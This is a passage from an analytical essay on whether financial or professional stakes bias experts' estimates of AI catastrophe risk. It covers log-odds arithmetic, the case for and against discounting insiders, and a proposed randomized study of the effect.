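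The bias compounds like this only if it points the same way at every step, and it may not. A shareholder may think powerful AI is more likely than other people do, and uncontrollable AI less likely. If three of the six answers rise by 0.3 and three fall by 0.3, the product is 1.5%, almost unchanged. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the risk into four components and says that nobody appears to have asked experts to estimate them, so we don't know whether experts with different stakes differ more at some steps than at others.

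The best-known number from the experiments, the odds ratio of 2.26 for predictions, should not be used in these calculations because it describes how many people predict an outcome, not how likely they think it is. Multiplying the odds of a 5% estimate by 2.26 would raise the estimate to 10.6%, but the experiments don't support that figure. As with the football fans' predictions, a small change in belief can produce a large change in what people predict. If estimates for an evenly split deck have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, hope need only raise them by 2.5 points and dread lower them by 2.5 points to produce an odds ratio of 2.26.

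Even a fairly large bias would explain little of the disagreement about AI. The adversarial collaboration's estimates of 20% and 0.12% differ by 5.3 in log-odds. If stakes had raised the first estimate by 0.3 log-odds and lowered the second by the same amount, the unbiased figures would be 15.6% and 0.16%, which still differ by a factor of almost 100. Stakes could explain the whole gap only if each shift were about nine times as large.

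### Whether to discount experts with a stake

Discounting an expert means giving her estimate less weight than that of someone who knows as much but has nothing at stake. The best argument for doing this starts with the lawyers, agents and forensic experts, whose situation is closer to that of AI experts than a card player's is. They had vague evidence and a side, and many of them gave biased numbers that they seem to have believed. Training did not protect the forensic experts from bias, and the agents who valued a company greatly underestimated their own. An AI expert's assurance that her employer doesn't influence her is therefore weak evidence, even if she is honest.

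What AI experts want is also linked to what they believe. In Field's survey, people who wanted human-level AI soon leaned towards agreeing that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, averaging 3.4 on the five-point scale. People who never wanted it built averaged 1.8. Wishful thinking would produce this pattern, but so would sensible reasoning, since believing that an off switch will work is a good reason to want the technology sooner.

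The best argument against discounting insiders' estimates is that it discards knowledge to remove an error that may be small. Suppose an insider's log-odds are biased by 0.3 and her other errors have a standard deviation of 1. An outsider has no bias but knows less, and her errors have a standard deviation of 1.5. The average squared error is 0.3² + 1² = 1.09 for the insider and 1.5² = 2.25 for the outsider, so anyone who could consult only one of them should choose the insider.

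The answer changes for a survey, because averaging reduces random errors but not a shared bias. If all their other errors are independent, the average of 100 insiders has a squared error of 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10, compared with about 0.02 for the average of 100 outsiders. The two averages are equally accurate with about 14 people in each group. A common stake is therefore a more serious objection to the average of a large, one-sided panel than to the opinion of one well-informed person. In practice, outsiders' advantage is smaller because they share errors too, from reading the same newspapers.

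Opponents of discounting can add that almost everyone who knows the subject has a stake in it. A reader who discounts only the estimates of company employees, or only those of safety researchers, will move closer to the group she still trusts, and she may trust that group because she already agreed with it.

### Why knowing the stake doesn't give a correction

Knowing that an expert has a stake doesn't make her estimate easy to correct, because we can't tell from the stake how far off the estimate is, and often can't tell in which direction.

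*The Economics of p(doom)* mentions that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have all suggested figures of about 10–25% while continuing to build the technology. Readers who agree that these men have a stake in AI may still correct their figures in different directions, upwards if they think alarm hurts such companies or downwards if they think it helps to sell their products.

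Psychological theory doesn't settle the direction of the bias either. Krizan and Windschitl suggested nine ways that wanting an outcome might influence how likely a person thinks it is, and five of them could make the person less optimistic. One of these five is imagining an outcome repeatedly. A safety researcher who spends her days writing disaster scenarios may therefore overestimate the chance of disaster, even though she badly wants to avoid it. An engineer who spends his days imagining cures for disease may be too optimistic for the same reason.

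The bias also varies between people and tasks. In the first four experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, some people leaned towards the dangerous pattern, but accuracy averaged 78.1% for harmless patterns and 69.8% for threatening ones. The researchers warn against using this 8.3-point gap to predict the size of the bias elsewhere, because it varied so much from one dot-display task to another. It therefore can't be used to predict the size of the bias in estimates of the risk of human extinction.

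Correcting an estimate for bias in the wrong direction makes it less accurate than leaving it alone. If an expert says 5% but would have said 6.6% without a stake in the outcome, a reader who assumes the stake raised her estimate by the same amount in log-odds will correct it to 3.8%, which doubles the error on that scale.

Even an accurate measure of average bias may do little to improve forecasts. Chen and colleagues knew that prices in markets on people's own goals were about four points too high, and they used earlier markets to correct prices in later ones. This improved the forecasts by only 1.5%, because the main problem was that prices didn't show who would succeed and who would fail. Similarly, subtracting a few points from every insider's estimate would not show which insiders are right.

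An estimate from someone with no stake would help, but language models probably can't provide one. Kauk asked 241 of them the extinction question and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. But 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have written, shaped by how developers trained them. Most of that writing, like the training, comes from people who have a stake.

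### A study that could measure the effect

Researchers could measure how a stake in the outcome influences experts' estimates by randomly assigning the stakes. They would recruit machine-learning researchers who work for neither an AI developer nor a safety organisation, and ask them about events that will be settled within two years. One could be whether a major government will restrict the release of an AI model on safety grounds. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave this a 25% chance of happening by 2028. This question is suitable because the evidence is vague and few participants could influence the answer.

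Everyone would first state a probability for each question and then read the same file of evidence. Chance would decide which of these groups each participant joined:

- people who receive $500 if the event happens
- people who receive $500 if it doesn't
- people who write a brief arguing that it will happen, for a fixed fee
- people who write a brief arguing that it won't, for the same fee
- people who learn only that the question is of special interest
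- people who get no stake, task or label

All participants would then state their probabilities again, in private and with the same small payment for accuracy. Comparing the two $500 groups would measure the effect of money, comparing the two groups of writers would measure the effect of taking a side, and the fifth group would show the effect of attention alone. In the first four groups, half the participants should learn their role before reading the file and half afterwards, to show whether the bias arises during reading.

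The study would have to be large. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations normally requires nearly 400 people per group. This study would need fewer because researchers could compare each person's second estimate with their first. If the two estimates correlate at 0.8 within each group, about 140 people per group are enough, or some 850 in all. Comparing those who learned their role early with those who learned it late would require more people.

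The researchers should also ask all participants for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. They can't sensibly pay participants according to that outcome, but they can assign them to argue for a high or a low figure and see whether their private estimates move in that direction.

Five hundred dollars and an afternoon of writing still give a person much less at stake than a career does. AI safety fellowships could provide a more realistic test if they chose by lottery among applicants they rated equally. Researchers would survey the winners and losers before the draw and again two years later. Selection could not explain a difference between the two groups, because every applicant had wanted the fellowship and chance decided who got it.

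The winners would also have learned more about AI risk, which is a good reason to change an estimate. To separate the two influences, the organisers could offer some of the losers the same course and reading, without the salary or the prospect of a post. If those people's estimates rose as much as the winners' did, the course would be the more likely cause. If only the winners' estimates rose, that would suggest the job had influenced them, although the cause could be daily contact with worried colleagues rather than the salary or the prospect of a post.
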